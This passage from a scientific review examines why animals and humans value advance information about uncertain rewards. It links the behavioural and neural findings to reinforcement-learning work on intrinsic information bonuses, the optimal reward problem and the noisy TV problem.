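Neither motive alone explains the results in the last column. If the monkeys had only wanted to see good cues, they should have searched most when a good cue was certain to be there. Wanting only to reduce uncertainty would have given them no reason to search after a 100 per cent cue, yet both monkeys searched far more after that cue than after a 0 per cent cue. Daddaoua and colleagues conclude that the monkeys had both motives.

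Distrust of the first cue probably doesn't explain why the monkeys checked it, because they rarely checked the 0 per cent cue, which was just as reliable. They also licked in expectation of juice after a 100 per cent cue whether or not they had found the hidden cue, so they evidently didn't think they had to find it to get the juice.

Boosted savouring explains the extra searching at 50 per cent, where the hidden cue could bring a pleasant surprise, but not the searching at 100 per cent, where the cue brought no surprise and so no boost.

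The two monkeys differed greatly in how much they searched. After a 50 per cent cue, one uncovered nothing on 9 per cent of trials and the other on 57 per cent. A choice task would have hidden this difference, because the monkey has to pick something to continue.

In the gaze experiment by White and colleagues, monkeys looked more at the picture that signaled an informative cue than at pictures that signaled twice as much juice on average. This is hard to explain if gaze simply follows the reward value of what the monkey sees.

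### Likely wins, unlikely wins and longer waits

At even odds, good and bad news are equally likely. Changing the odds should help to separate the explanations. Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues did this with 39 people in *The value of what's to come* (2020). Before each choice, participants saw the chance of a rewarding picture (5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent) and the length of the wait (1 to 40 seconds). They then chose between "Find out now" and "Keep it secret".

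The preference for finding out grew with the wait, as in the earlier experiments, but the chance of a reward had no detectable effect on average. Someone who wants to reduce uncertainty should care much more about early news when the chance is 50 per cent than when it is 5 per cent, because the variance is 0.25 rather than 0.0475 and the entropy is 1 bit rather than 0.29. The absence of a detectable peak at 50 per cent is therefore evidence against uncertainty reduction as the motive.

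This result is also a problem for the simple version of boosted savouring, which predicts a peak at the same probability. Iigaya and colleagues report that their full model still captured people's choices across the different probabilities when fitted to each person. The effect of probability varied between people, and a flat average of 39 people can hide opposite patterns, so the result is weaker evidence against both explanations than it first appears.

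Like the monkeys' preference for earlier cues, the effect of the wait isn't evidence for savouring over a dislike of doubt. The effect can be explained by a dislike of each second spent in doubt, but not by the number of bits, since the result of a coin toss contains one bit however long the wait.

The participants made their choices in a brain scanner. While they waited, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, followed the model's changing estimate of anticipatory pleasure more closely than it followed the expected reward. This supports the claim that the wait has its own value. However, the comparison with expected reward doesn't rule out relief at knowing the answer, which might also last through the wait.

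Two signals can carry different kinds of news but remove the same amount of uncertainty. Suppose the chance of a win is one half. A quarter of the time, the first signal shows that a win is certain; otherwise, it lowers the chance of a win to one third. A quarter of the time, the second signal shows that a loss is certain; otherwise, it raises the chance of a win to two thirds. Both leave the same average uncertainty, whether measured in bits or as variance, so someone who only wants to reduce uncertainty should be indifferent between them.

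In the simple model of boosted savouring, the extra pleasure is the chance of winning after the news multiplied by the size of the surprise, up to a constant factor. The average is 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1/3 × 1/6, or about 0.17, for the signal that can announce a win, and 0.75 × 2/3 × 1/6, or about 0.08, for the signal that can announce a loss. A person who savours surprises should therefore strongly prefer the signal that can announce a win. The chooser who squares her chances gets one third from each signal, so not every convex curve predicts a preference for good news. Daddaoua and colleagues avoided first cues of 25 and 75 per cent because such lopsided odds could have complicated their comparison.

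### Bad prospects and people who would rather not know

If animals only want to end their uncertainty, they should want news of a possible punishment for the same reason that they want news of a possible drink. In older experiments, animals learned to get warnings of electric shocks that they couldn't avoid. But animals that get warnings also learn when they are safe, which is good news, and they may be able to brace themselves when they know a shock is coming. Beierholm and Dayan consider the experiments with punishment less precise than the 2009 task with water.

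Their model can predict either preference. If the prospect of a large punishment keeps an animal engaged, the model predicts that the animal will prefer the uninformative cue, because disengaging makes that cue seem less bad than it is. If the prospect makes the animal disengage, the model predicts that it will prefer information.

*A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information about uncertain rewards* (2021) reports that attitudes to information about rewards and about punishments are distinct, in both behaviour and neural activity. Some groups of prefrontal neurons mostly anticipated news about rewards, and others mostly news about punishments. This counts against a single drive to reduce all uncertainty. Savouring rewards and dreading punishments would produce two attitudes, but so would separate desires to know about each.

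People also treat good and bad prospects differently. Vellani and colleagues found that people who had not taken L-DOPA preferred to learn about possible gains rather than possible losses. Charpentier and colleagues found that the midbrain responded more strongly to news about possible gains. Uncertainty reduction alone doesn't predict this bias, because losses can be just as uncertain as gains. We would expect it if people savour good news and dread bad news.

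A person can want less news about losses without avoiding it. Boosted savouring allows for avoidance, because in the model a person who attaches a large enough negative value to missing a reward will choose "Keep it secret". Uncertainty reduction can explain avoidance only if another motive outweighs the wish to know.

Some evidence suggests that avoiders have both motives. In the 2024 cross-species study, the few people who were averse to information generally minded it less when it resolved more uncertainty. Dread alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since a wider spread of outcomes makes the bad news worse.

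### Do gamblers want to know more?

Some theories use the same mechanism, such as giving too much weight to the best outcomes, to explain why people and animals like early news and why they like risk. If these theories are right, those that seek risks should also seek information, and those that avoid risks should tend to avoid information.

*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports no such link. Most of the people in the study were averse to risk and most of the monkeys sought it, yet both species valued information more when the reward was more uncertain. Among the people, this held for those who avoided risk, those who sought it and those who were neutral. One monkey was neutral towards risk overall but varied from session to session, and it gave up more for information about uncertain rewards both when it was avoiding risk and when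 it was seeking it.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues conclude that information is an incentive in its own right, separate from attitudes to risk. This result counts against versions of conditioned reinforcement and savouring in which the same overweighting of good outcomes produces both the preference for information and the attitude to risk.

This result is weaker evidence against boosted savouring. The study measured risk attitude by how much uncertainty added to the value of an offer without an informative cue, and the value of information by how much more the cue added. In the model of Iigaya and colleagues, the boost depends on the surprise that an informative cue brings, so a person who dislikes risky rewards could still enjoy good news about them and therefore value early information. Boosted savouring is also compatible with the finding that the value people and monkeys place on information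 depends on the spread of possible rewards and not on the number of bits, because a wider spread brings larger surprises.

### Seeking uncertainty when no reward is at stake

All of these tests involve a reward or a punishment, so hopes and fears about it could have affected the results. Iki and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no rewards. When a monkey touched one of two buttons, a puppet popped up from behind a hedge, hid, and popped up again. One button made the puppet appear in moderately unpredictable places. The other made its position almost constant in one experiment and completely random in another.

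Monkeys often favour one colour or one side of the screen, so the researchers also ran sessions in which the buttons made the same sounds but no puppet appeared. When the alternative was almost constant, the monkeys' estimated chance of choosing the moderately unpredictable button was 47.5 per cent without the puppet and 57.1 per cent with it. When the alternative was random, the figures were 46.4 and 59.9 per cent. In the experiment with the almost constant alternative, the monkeys also pressed the moderately unpredictable button again in less than half the time they took to press the other one again.

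The effect on choices is modest. Only eight monkeys in one experiment and five in the other played enough to be included. In the experiment with the almost constant puppet, 57 per cent could be distinguished from 50 per cent only with the comparison sessions.

Still, the monkeys had no juice to savour, and no cue in the game had ever predicted juice. Conditioned reinforcement and savouring therefore can't explain why they would prefer one button, so they can't account for everything that people call curiosity. A dislike of uncertainty doesn't explain the result either, because a monkey that wanted to avoid uncertainty would have chosen the puppet that always appeared in nearly the same place. These monkeys preferred a puppet whose position they could partly predict, which suggests that they were interested in events they could still learn from.

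## When should a limited agent be rewarded for gathering information?

Animals' habit of giving up food for useless news may have survived natural selection because information is so often useful. An animal that can't work out in advance which information will help could do better over its whole life by finding information rewarding in general, even if it sometimes gives up food for news it cannot use.

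Research on artificial agents can make this idea exact by separating the reward that scores an agent's performance from the reward that guides its learning. Engineers usually use one reward for both. If an agent can do well by valuing something that does not itself add to its score, the two rewards need to differ.

### One reward to score the agent, another to guide it

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the designer reward, which measures how well the agent has done, from the internal reward, which the agent learns from or plans with. For an animal, evolution acts as the designer, and the designer reward is fitness. The internal reward is whatever the animal finds rewarding without having to learn it, such as a sweet taste.

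The optimal reward problem is the search for the internal reward that makes a given agent score best on the designer reward:

$$r^{*}_{A}=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

- *A* is the agent, including its memory, its senses and its way of learning and planning, but not its reward.
- *r* is a candidate internal reward, and *R*ₐ is the set of internal rewards that this agent could use.
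- *E* is an environment, and *P* says how likely each environment is.
- *h* is the history of one lifetime, meaning everything the agent observes and does when it lives in *E* with reward *r*.
- *F*(*h*) is the designer reward for that lifetime, such as the number of worms eaten.

The two expectations average over environments and over luck within each environment. The solution, *r*\*, is the internal reward with the highest average score. The internal reward the agent collects doesn't count towards that score, and affects it only by changing what the agent does.

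The problem contains one search inside another. The outer search is for a good reward, and it captures what the environments have in common. The inner search is the agent's own learning, which captures the details of its particular environment. For example, a rat can inherit a taste for sugar but has to learn where to find it.

If the set of candidates includes the designer reward, the best internal reward cannot do worse than the designer reward. This follows from the definition, so it does not show how much better the best internal reward will be or whether it will include a bonus for information.

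### Why an unlimited agent needs no bonus

If an agent has perfect memory, unlimited time to compute and correct beliefs about how likely each environment is, using the designer reward as its internal reward will lead it to the behaviour with the highest expected score. No other internal reward can improve on that. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) accordingly state in *Strong Mitigation* that solving the optimal reward problem helps only limited agents.

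Like Good's ideal chooser, the unlimited agent still gathers information whenever its instrumental value is greater than its cost.

A limited agent guided by the designer reward may behave far worse than it could, and a different internal reward can improve its behaviour. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a simulated bird that could see where a worm was, and varied how many moves ahead it could plan. When the bird planned no moves ahead, it acted at random whatever its reward. When it planned eight or more, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and the designer reward was the best one. Between those extremes, an extra reward for actions it had not tried recently improved its score, in some cases by at least as much as planning two more moves ahead.

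### A forgetful bird and a dark room

Singh and colleagues tested a bird with a different limitation. It lived on a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square. It could plan any distance ahead, but its model of the world treated what it sensed at that moment as all there was to know, so it couldn't take into account which corridors it had just searched.

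| Internal reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only (the designer reward) | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

With a reward for eating only, the bird usually got stuck, because its model predicted food wherever it had found food before. The best internal reward weighted eating at 0.147 and the quantity 1 − 1/*c* at 0.989, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This made the bird search the corridors systematically, without ever stopping. In most applications, engineers want exploration to decrease once an agent has learned its task, but here it remained useful because there was always another hidden worm to find.

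The gap between 1.1 and 408.7 overstates the bonus's benefit, because the bird with the designer reward had no other way of exploring and did far worse than chance. Random movement is a fairer comparison, and the bonus improves on it nearly sevenfold. A bonus also doesn't fully replace the missing memory. In a longer run of the same task by Sorg and colleagues, an agent that kept track of where it had searched ate 0.115 worms per step, while the forgetful bird with the best reward ate 0.075.

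In another of their simulations, the best reward discouraged the bird from going where it was most confused. Two squares in the middle of the grid formed a dark room, where the bird couldn't tell which square it was on. With the designer reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward raised this to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 the bird could get by taking the best possible route around the room. This reward combined a large penalty for places where the bird's predictions kept failing with a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The bonus got the bird to build a model and faded with experience.

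So a limited agent shouldn't always find uncertainty attractive. The forgetful bird could resolve its uncertainty by searching, but the dark-room bird's model would remain wrong however long it stayed.

In both simulations, the researchers chose reward components they expected to help, and a computer search then found the best weights for them. The results show that a reward for exploring can beat the designer reward by a wide margin, but not that evolution, starting from scratch, would produce the same components.

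### An agent that plans one step ahead

A smaller example shows how an information bonus works and how it fails. Food worth 1 is in one of two places, with equal probability. The agent can guess, which ends the trial and finds the food half the time, or it can look, which reveals where the food is but takes one step. Delaying the food by one step multiplies its value by 0.9, so looking first is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.5 on average. The designer therefore wants the agent to look.

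Suppose the agent plans only one step ahead, so it always takes the action with the highest expected reward on the next step. On that step, guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 and looking has an expected reward of 0, because the food comes later. The agent therefore guesses and earns 0.5 on average.

The agent's internal reward now includes an information bonus *b* every time it looks. The designer still counts only the food.

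| Bonus | First action | Once it knows where the food is | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Guess | – | 0.5 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Look | Eat | 0.9 |
| Above 1 | Look | Look again, for ever | 0 |

In the middle row, the expected reward for looking is *b*, more than the 0.5 for guessing. Once the agent knows where the food is, the expected reward for eating is 1, more than *b*. In the last row, the expected reward for looking again is always higher than for eating, so the agent never eats.

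The bonus makes up for the step that the agent can't foresee. An agent that planned two steps ahead would assign looking a value of 0.9, and a bonus of 0.9 gives the short-sighted agent the same estimate. When the odds are even, any bonus between 0.5 and 1 works equally well, but the exact size matters when the odds vary. If the likelier place has the food with probability *p*, guessing is worth *p*, so the agent should look whenever *p* is below 0.9. But with a bonus of *b*, it looks whenever *p* is below *b*. If the bonus is 0.6 and *p* is 0.8, it guesses and scores 0.8, when looking would have earned 0.9. Only a bonus of 0.9 leads to the right choice at every *p*, so that is the optimal bonus when the odds vary widely.

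### When the world or the agent changes

In the standard task, a cue reveals the coming reward but can't change it. If the experimenter charges a fee for the cue at the moment of choice, the same agent will pay any fee smaller than *b*. The cue adds nothing to the designer's score, so each purchase lowers that score by the fee.

The bonus may still be the best one for the agent's life as a whole. Suppose a fraction *q* of its trials offer a useless cue for a fee of 0.1, and the rest are searches for food at even odds. A bonus of 0.6 gains 0.4 on every search and loses 0.1 on every useless cue, so it raises the average score as long as

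$$0.4\,(1-q) > 0.1\,q$$

This holds until four trials out of five offer only useless cues. The calculation assumes that the internal reward can't differ between the two kinds of trial. If it could, the optimal reward would include the bonus only in searches, and the agent would never give up anything for a useless cue. The calculation doesn't show whether the choices of real animals fit this account.

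Improving the agent can also make a helpful bonus harmful. Suppose the bonus is 0.6 and the agent now plans two steps ahead. Once it knows where the food is, it can eat now for 1, or look again and then eat for 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. It looks again, and because it faces the same choice at every step, it never eats. Any bonus above 0.1 has this effect, whereas the agent would have scored 0.9 with no bonus.

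These failures depend on the agent earning the bonus every time it looks, even when it learns nothing new. If it earned the bonus only for learning something, a second look would gain it nothing, and both agents would look once and then eat. Even a bonus above 1 would then be harmless in this task.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, found a similar dependence on agent and environment in a simulation with no information bonus. A learning agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them to a pond and use them to get fish, worth 1 each. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. The best internal reward led the agent to eat worms if its lifetime was 25,000 steps or less, and to fish if it was 26,000 or more. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward penalised eating fish, because the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards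 to benefit. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, fishing became harder to learn, and the best reward led to fishing only at longer lifetimes.

Finding a suitable reward also takes computing time. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 candidates in one experiment, and a designer could use that time for deeper planning instead. Bratman and colleagues tested this trade-off by giving agents a fixed amount of computing time per decision. Agents that spent some of it improving their internal reward did better than agents that spent all of it pursuing the designer reward. Evolution can spread its search for rewards over a great many generations.

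### The noisy television

An agent that gets a bonus only for new information can still go wrong, because it needs a way to measure what is new. One common measure is prediction error. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its bonus is the size of its error. In an unexplored room, the errors are large at first and shrink as the agent learns, so the falling bonus leads it to explore elsewhere.

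This arrangement fails when the agent encounters a television that changes channels at random. The agent can never predict the next picture, so the bonus never shrinks and the agent stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Each new picture contains information in Shannon's sense, but that information has no instrumental value.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, simulated the problem with eight places in a row. The agent started at one end, and the only real reward, worth 1, was at the other. At the second and third places it could "watch TV", which moved it at random to one of those two places. Its prediction was wrong half the time, however long it watched. With a large enough bonus for prediction error, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and collected almost no real reward. At the smallest bonus for which they report this result,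 the agent received an average of 1 per step from watching TV, as much as the real reward at the far end.

The problem also occurs in more complicated settings, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a computer game in which points are very rare. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents with a popular novelty bonus tend to seek out risky situations in the game, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

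Other bonuses have weaknesses too. An agent could earn a bonus for seeing things it has rarely seen before. It would then lose interest in a television with a few channels, but not in one with endless new channels. If the agent is instead rewarded for predicting correctly, it may sit facing a blank wall, which is easy to predict. Rewarding correct predictions can be useful where surprises are dangerous, as they are for a driverless car, but it works poorly in a safe place that the agent ought to explore.

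### What the agent knows and where it is

Lidayan and colleagues explain these failures by dividing the value of an agent's situation into two parts. Let *s* be its physical state, *h* everything it has observed so far and *h*₀ what it knew at the start. *V*\* is the future reward that an ideal learner could expect. Then

$$V^*(s,h)=\big[V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)\big]+V^*(s,h_0)$$

The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much the agent's prospects have improved because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is what its physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing. Walking towards food in plain view raises the value of opportunity, while finding out that one part of a maze is empty can raise the value of information, since the agent can search elsewhere. Watching an hour of random television changes neither. A bonus for prediction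 error works only when errors tend to come with useful discoveries.

Their example of a caterpillar shows why ordinary learning algorithms may need such a bonus. The caterpillar hatches on a weed, where it can eat food worth 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10 per cent chance of having food worth 150 per step, and otherwise has none. Moving between the plants reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95.

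1. Staying on the weed for ever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420.
2. Moving to the bush and staying there whatever it finds is worth about 280 on average.
3. Trying the bush, and returning to the weed if the bush is empty, is worth about 600.

Many common algorithms pick the best fixed plan given current beliefs. They compare the first two plans and leave the caterpillar on the weed. Unlike the short-sightedness in the food example, this limitation can affect algorithms that look very far ahead, because they don't account for the caterpillar changing its plan after tasting the bush. By the same arithmetic, a one-off bonus of 160 for the first taste would be enough to get it to try the bush.

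The value of information in this sense depends on whether the news is good. If the caterpillar on the weed learned that the bush was empty, its prospects would fall from 600 to 420, so the discovery would be worth −180. Learning that the bush was full would raise them to 2,845. The instrumental value of knowing about the bush in advance, averaged over both possibilities, is about 62. An internal reward that copied the bracketed term exactly would therefore punish the caterpillar for an unlucky discovery, even though finding out was the right thing to do.

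### Bonuses that cancel out

Lidayan and colleagues also prove that a certain kind of bonus can't distract an ideal learner for ever. The designer chooses a number *φ*(*h*), called a potential, that says how desirable the agent's history is so far, for example because of how much it has learned. At each step the agent earns

$$\gamma\,\varphi(h_t)-\varphi(h_{t-1})$$

where *γ* is the discount factor. When we add these payments up over a lifetime, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the starting value. The total is therefore the same whatever the agent does, and the learning strategy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. A related result covers agents that learn a single fixed way of behaving. If the potential can only rise and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on it can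 hardly affect which behaviour is best.

They illustrated this with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. One group of simulated agents had a potential equal to the number of different levers they had tried. These agents tried more levers than agents with no bonus did, and still settled on the lever that gave the reward. Another group earned a bonus for varying their last ten pulls, and they kept switching away from the right lever because doing so continued to earn them the bonus.

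But the proofs concern agents that maximise their reward, and limited agents often don't. In the food example, let the potential be *x* once the agent knows where the food is, and zero before that and after the trial ends. The first look now gives a reward of 0.9*x*, eating afterwards gives 1 − *x*, and a second look gives −0.1*x*. An agent that plans the whole trial values looking and then eating at 0.9*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*) = 0.9, whatever *x* is, so the bonus can't mislead it. An agent that plans one step ahead doesn't take account of the *x* subtracted from the reward for eating until it has already looked. If *x* is 0.8, it looks and then eats. If *x* is 2, it looks, but then eating would give −1 and another look would give −0.2. It therefore keeps looking forever.

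A bonus that fades away can also be the wrong remedy for a permanent limitation. The bird that forgot which corridors it had searched needed a lifelong reason to explore, and it would probably have got stuck again once the bonus ran out. Singh and colleagues make much the same argument against an older kind of cancelling bonus whose potential depends only on the physical state.

Forbes and colleagues used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to test three earlier methods of making a bonus safe in this sense. Two make the bonus cancel out, and the third shrinks it to zero during training. None did better than the plain novelty bonus, although that bonus can mislead agents. Forbes and colleagues' own method adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best, and they report that this method beat the plain bonus.

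## Does the evidence fit the optimal reward account?

In the optimal reward account, natural selection gave animals with limited cognitive abilities an internal bonus for gaining information, because information is usually useful in the wild. Animals still get this bonus in laboratory tasks where they cannot use the information. The account proposes a reason the preference exists but leaves open how it works. The bonus could come from relief from doubt, from savouring a coming reward, or from overvaluing a cue that signals a good outcome.

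The account requires the bonus to be largely inborn. Singh and colleagues collect older findings which suggest that an interest in exploring is largely inborn. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings food or comfort. The chance to explore also keeps its appeal when no other reward follows, whereas a conditioned reinforcer loses its appeal under those conditions.

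This last argument doesn't apply to the standard task, where water still follows the good cue every time. A rat in a new maze also has a lot to learn, unlike a monkey that has seen the same two targets thousands of times.

### Which limits could a bonus make up for?

A bonus could make up for planning only a short way ahead or for a weak memory, as it did for the simulated agents. It could also help an animal that observes only part of its surroundings and acts on a rough average of the possibilities when it could have checked which was true. Or it might help an animal that is slow at credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier action earned a reward, which can take many repetitions when food comes long after the action.

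A simulation by Singh and colleagues shows how an extra reward can help with slow credit assignment. An agent that learned by trial and error lived for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, and for the first half of its life the boxes were empty. The best internal reward the researchers found gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was just opening and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they had already learned how to reach and open the boxes when food appeared.

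However, the agent could always see whether each box was open, so it gained no information by opening one. The simulation shows that selection can favour a reward for a step towards getting food. This is a weaker claim than saying that selection favours a reward for information.

### Informative cues as fuel for learning

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggested that the preference for advance information helps animals learn. Animals learn from rewards and also from cues that predict rewards. Learning from cues is faster and more reliable, but it works only if the cues predict something. On NoInfo trials, the monkeys' dopamine neurons received no information about the reward until the water came.

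Informative cues can help an animal learn which actions lead to food. Suppose an animal tries two new actions equally often. The first always leads to food and the second never does, but the same uninformative cue follows both, and the animal values that cue at 0.5. A plain temporal-difference learner updates the value of each action only from the cue that follows it, so it will value both actions at 0.5 however long it practises. If a familiar good cue follows the first action and a familiar bad cue follows the second, it learns that the first is worth 1 and the second 0.

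A common remedy is TD(*λ*), in which each prediction error also changes the values of earlier states and actions. The change is multiplied by *λ* for each step back. If the uninformative wait lasts *d* steps, the learner learns a difference of *λ*^*d* between the two actions, when the true difference is 1. With *λ* at 0.9 and a wait of ten steps, the learned difference is about 0.35. Early information therefore helps this learner most when the wait is long. A learner that remembered what it had done until the food came would not need the cue.

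The fuel argument is therefore a version of the optimal reward account in which the agent's limitation is slow credit assignment. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka make this connection themselves, comparing the value of information to the internal rewards that engineers give artificial agents.

They also point out a paradox in the standard models, which depend on informative cues but make no effort to get them. In their simulation, TD(*λ*) learners even avoided advance information. A plain learner values both options at 0.5 in the earlier calculation, so the avoidance probably arises because the learner's errors affect what it tries next. Suppose it starts with both estimates at 0.5 and moves an estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result. A bad cue lowers the estimate for Info to 0.4, so the learner switches to NoInfo and doesn't find out that 0.4 is too low. A good cue raises the estimate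 to 0.6, so the learner chooses Info again and soon gets a bad cue. The uninformative cue hardly changes the estimate for NoInfo. Over time, the learner chooses Info less often than NoInfo, although the two are worth the same.

If that explanation is right, trials that offer only the Info target should weaken the avoidance, because they force the learner to correct its estimate. A third of the monkeys' trials were of this kind. But correcting the estimate would only make the learner indifferent again, so the monkeys' strong preference for Info must come from something these models lack.

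The fuel argument explains why such a preference would help an animal that is still learning, but not why a monkey keeps choosing the Info option when it has nothing left to learn about the task, unless the preference is inborn or slow to fade. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also make the stronger claim that any system that learns from predictions must seek out advance information. The goldfish results count against this claim, because the fish learned what the colours meant but showed no interest in seeing them early.

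### Birds that would leave after bad news

*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) explains the preference without giving information any value of its own. In its account, animals want as much food per minute as possible. A predator in the wild that sees its prey escape gives up the chase and looks for something else, but a starling in the laboratory that sees the "no food" cue has to sit out the full delay.

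The model starts from classical foraging theory. A predator searches for a time *s*, then chases prey of type *i* for a time *t*, catches it with probability *pᵢ* and, if successful, spends a time *h* handling it. Counting each catch as 1, its rate of food intake is

$$R_i=\frac{p_i}{s+t+p_i h}$$

A predator that learns at once whether the prey will escape pays for the chase only when it is going to succeed:

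$$R_{\text{Info}}=\frac{p_{\text{Info}}}{s+p_{\text{Info}}(t+h)}$$

Suppose handling takes no time, the wait is 10 seconds, and the chance of food is 0.2 with cues and 0.5 without. If *s* is the search time in seconds, the cued option yields 0.2/(*s* + 2) portions per second and the uncued option yields 0.5/(*s* + 10), so the cued option is better when *s* is less than about 3.3. With a search of 1 second, the rates are 0.067 and 0.045. A choice that looks like a serious error in the laboratory would therefore be right where prey is plentiful and the animal is free to leave.

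The starlings' trials were 25 seconds apart, however. If we count that gap as search time, the option without cues would yield nearly twice as much food even for a bird that could leave. To predict a preference for Info, Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore have to assume that the birds also ignore the search time. Setting *s* to zero in both formulas gives the ratio

$$\frac{R_{\text{Info}}}{R_{\text{NoInfo}}}=\frac{t+p_{\text{NoInfo}}\,h}{p_{\text{NoInfo}}\,(t+h)}$$

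The Info option's chance of food cancels out of the ratio, which is greater than 1 whenever the other option is uncertain. So the birds should prefer Info however rarely it leads to food.

The researchers justify ignoring search time partly with learning theory. If an animal judges each option against the overall richness of its surroundings, that richness affects both options equally and doesn't change which one it prefers. They also argue that wild starlings mostly meet prey one at a time. In the example, the cued prey yields 0.2 portions for an average chase of 2 seconds, or 0.1 per second, and the other yields 0.05 per second. A bird that meets them separately can chase both, or only the better one if food is plentiful, and it ranks them correctly without considering search time. It chooses wrongly only when both appear together and it has to give one up.

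*Rational choice, context dependence, and the value of information in European starlings* (Freidin and Kacelnik, 2011) provides some independent support for the optimal reward account. Starlings given cues about which context they were in made worse choices when two kinds of prey appeared together, but better choices when prey appeared in sequence. We would expect this if the birds' decision-making is suited to sequential encounters.

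### What the starlings did

Vasconcelos and colleagues first tested six starlings with food chances of 0.2 for Info and 0.5 for NoInfo. The birds came to choose Info 99.9 per cent of the time. Lowering its food chance to 0.15 and then 0.10 made no difference, although at 0.10 the birds were giving up 80 per cent of the food they could have had. At 0.05 they chose Info about 75 per cent of the time, but individual birds varied so much that this average was not reliably different from random choice. Ajuwon and colleagues, in their goldfish paper, describe the preference at 0.05 as significant, but the original test does not support that. When Info never led to food, the birds stopped choosing it.

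The birds understood the cues. When choosing directly between them, they picked the "certain food" cue over the uninformative ones more than 80 per cent of the time, and the "no food" cue about 5 per cent of the time.

A second experiment used three groups of five or six birds. A control group repeated the first result. Another group found out only at the end of the 10-second wait whether food was coming, and these birds chose NoInfo almost every time, which gave them the most food. In the last group, a cue appeared on Info trials only when no food was coming. These birds preferred NoInfo at first, but after a few sessions they switched to Info, eventually choosing it 98 per cent of the time, so they got less food as they learned the task.

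All of this fits the foraging model, but much of it also fits other explanations. A bird that gets the news at the last moment has no time to savour it and hardly any doubt left to escape. The third group is more informative, because it had no visible good cue to attract it. But a blank key may have become a good sign, as with the rats that heard only bad news.

Two results fit the model less well. Its formula implies that a food chance of 0.05 should be as attractive as one of 0.2. It also gives a ratio of exactly 1 when the alternative always leads to food, so birds should at best be indifferent between certain food and a 50% chance of food with cues. But in the 1990 experiment by Spetch and colleagues, pigeons increasingly chose the 50% chance as the wait grew longer. Pigeons also live mainly on seeds, which they don't have to chase, so the example of an abandoned chase fits them poorly,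 though they might still benefit from leaving a bare patch of ground quickly.

### Curiosity about what will be useful later

In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths ask what a rational agent ought to be curious about. Like the optimal reward account, theirs is normative, meaning it begins with what would serve the agent well. They propose that human curiosity is a mechanism that approximates this ideal.

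In their model, an agent will meet various things again and earns a reward each time it responds correctly. It meets thing *k* with probability *pₖ* and knows the right response with probability *cₖ*, so its knowledge is worth the sum of *pₖcₖ*. Confidence grows with the number of past encounters *hₖ*, quickly at first and then more slowly, as 1 − e^(−*γₖhₖ*), where *γₖ* is how easy the thing is to learn. Curiosity is the gain in value from one more small step of learning:

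$$\Omega_k\approx\gamma_k\,p_k\,e^{-\gamma_k h_k}$$

If past encounters don't predict future ones, curiosity is highest for things the agent has never seen. If the agent will mostly meet things it has often met before, *pₖ* is proportional to *hₖ*, and curiosity peaks at *hₖ* = 1/*γₖ*, when the agent is about 63 per cent confident. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco who has no interest in the weather in Kakamega until a new job takes them there. They report experiments in which people's curiosity changed with the structure of the environment in the way the model predicts.

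The model does not predict a preference for useless news in the standard task. A well-trained monkey has seen each cue thousands of times, so the exponential term is almost zero, and there is no correct response to learn anyway. Dubey and Griffiths expect curiosity only to approximate the ideal, so a monkey's interest in useless news could be a mistake, but then the model doesn't explain the size or persistence of the interest. The model applies better to the macaques that preferred a partly predictable puppet, since they could still learn something about where it would appear.

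### Setting predictions against findings

If animals inherit a bonus of fixed worth for information, then in the standard task they should accept food losses up to that worth and refuse larger ones. The fuel account predicts the same, but in the foraging model the lost food shouldn't matter at all. Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik, in *Paradoxical choice in rats*, found that rats gave up as much as 20 per cent of their potential food for the Info option but reversed their preference when the loss was 60 per cent. The rats seem to have had a limit on the loss they would accept, as the bonus and fuel accounts predict.

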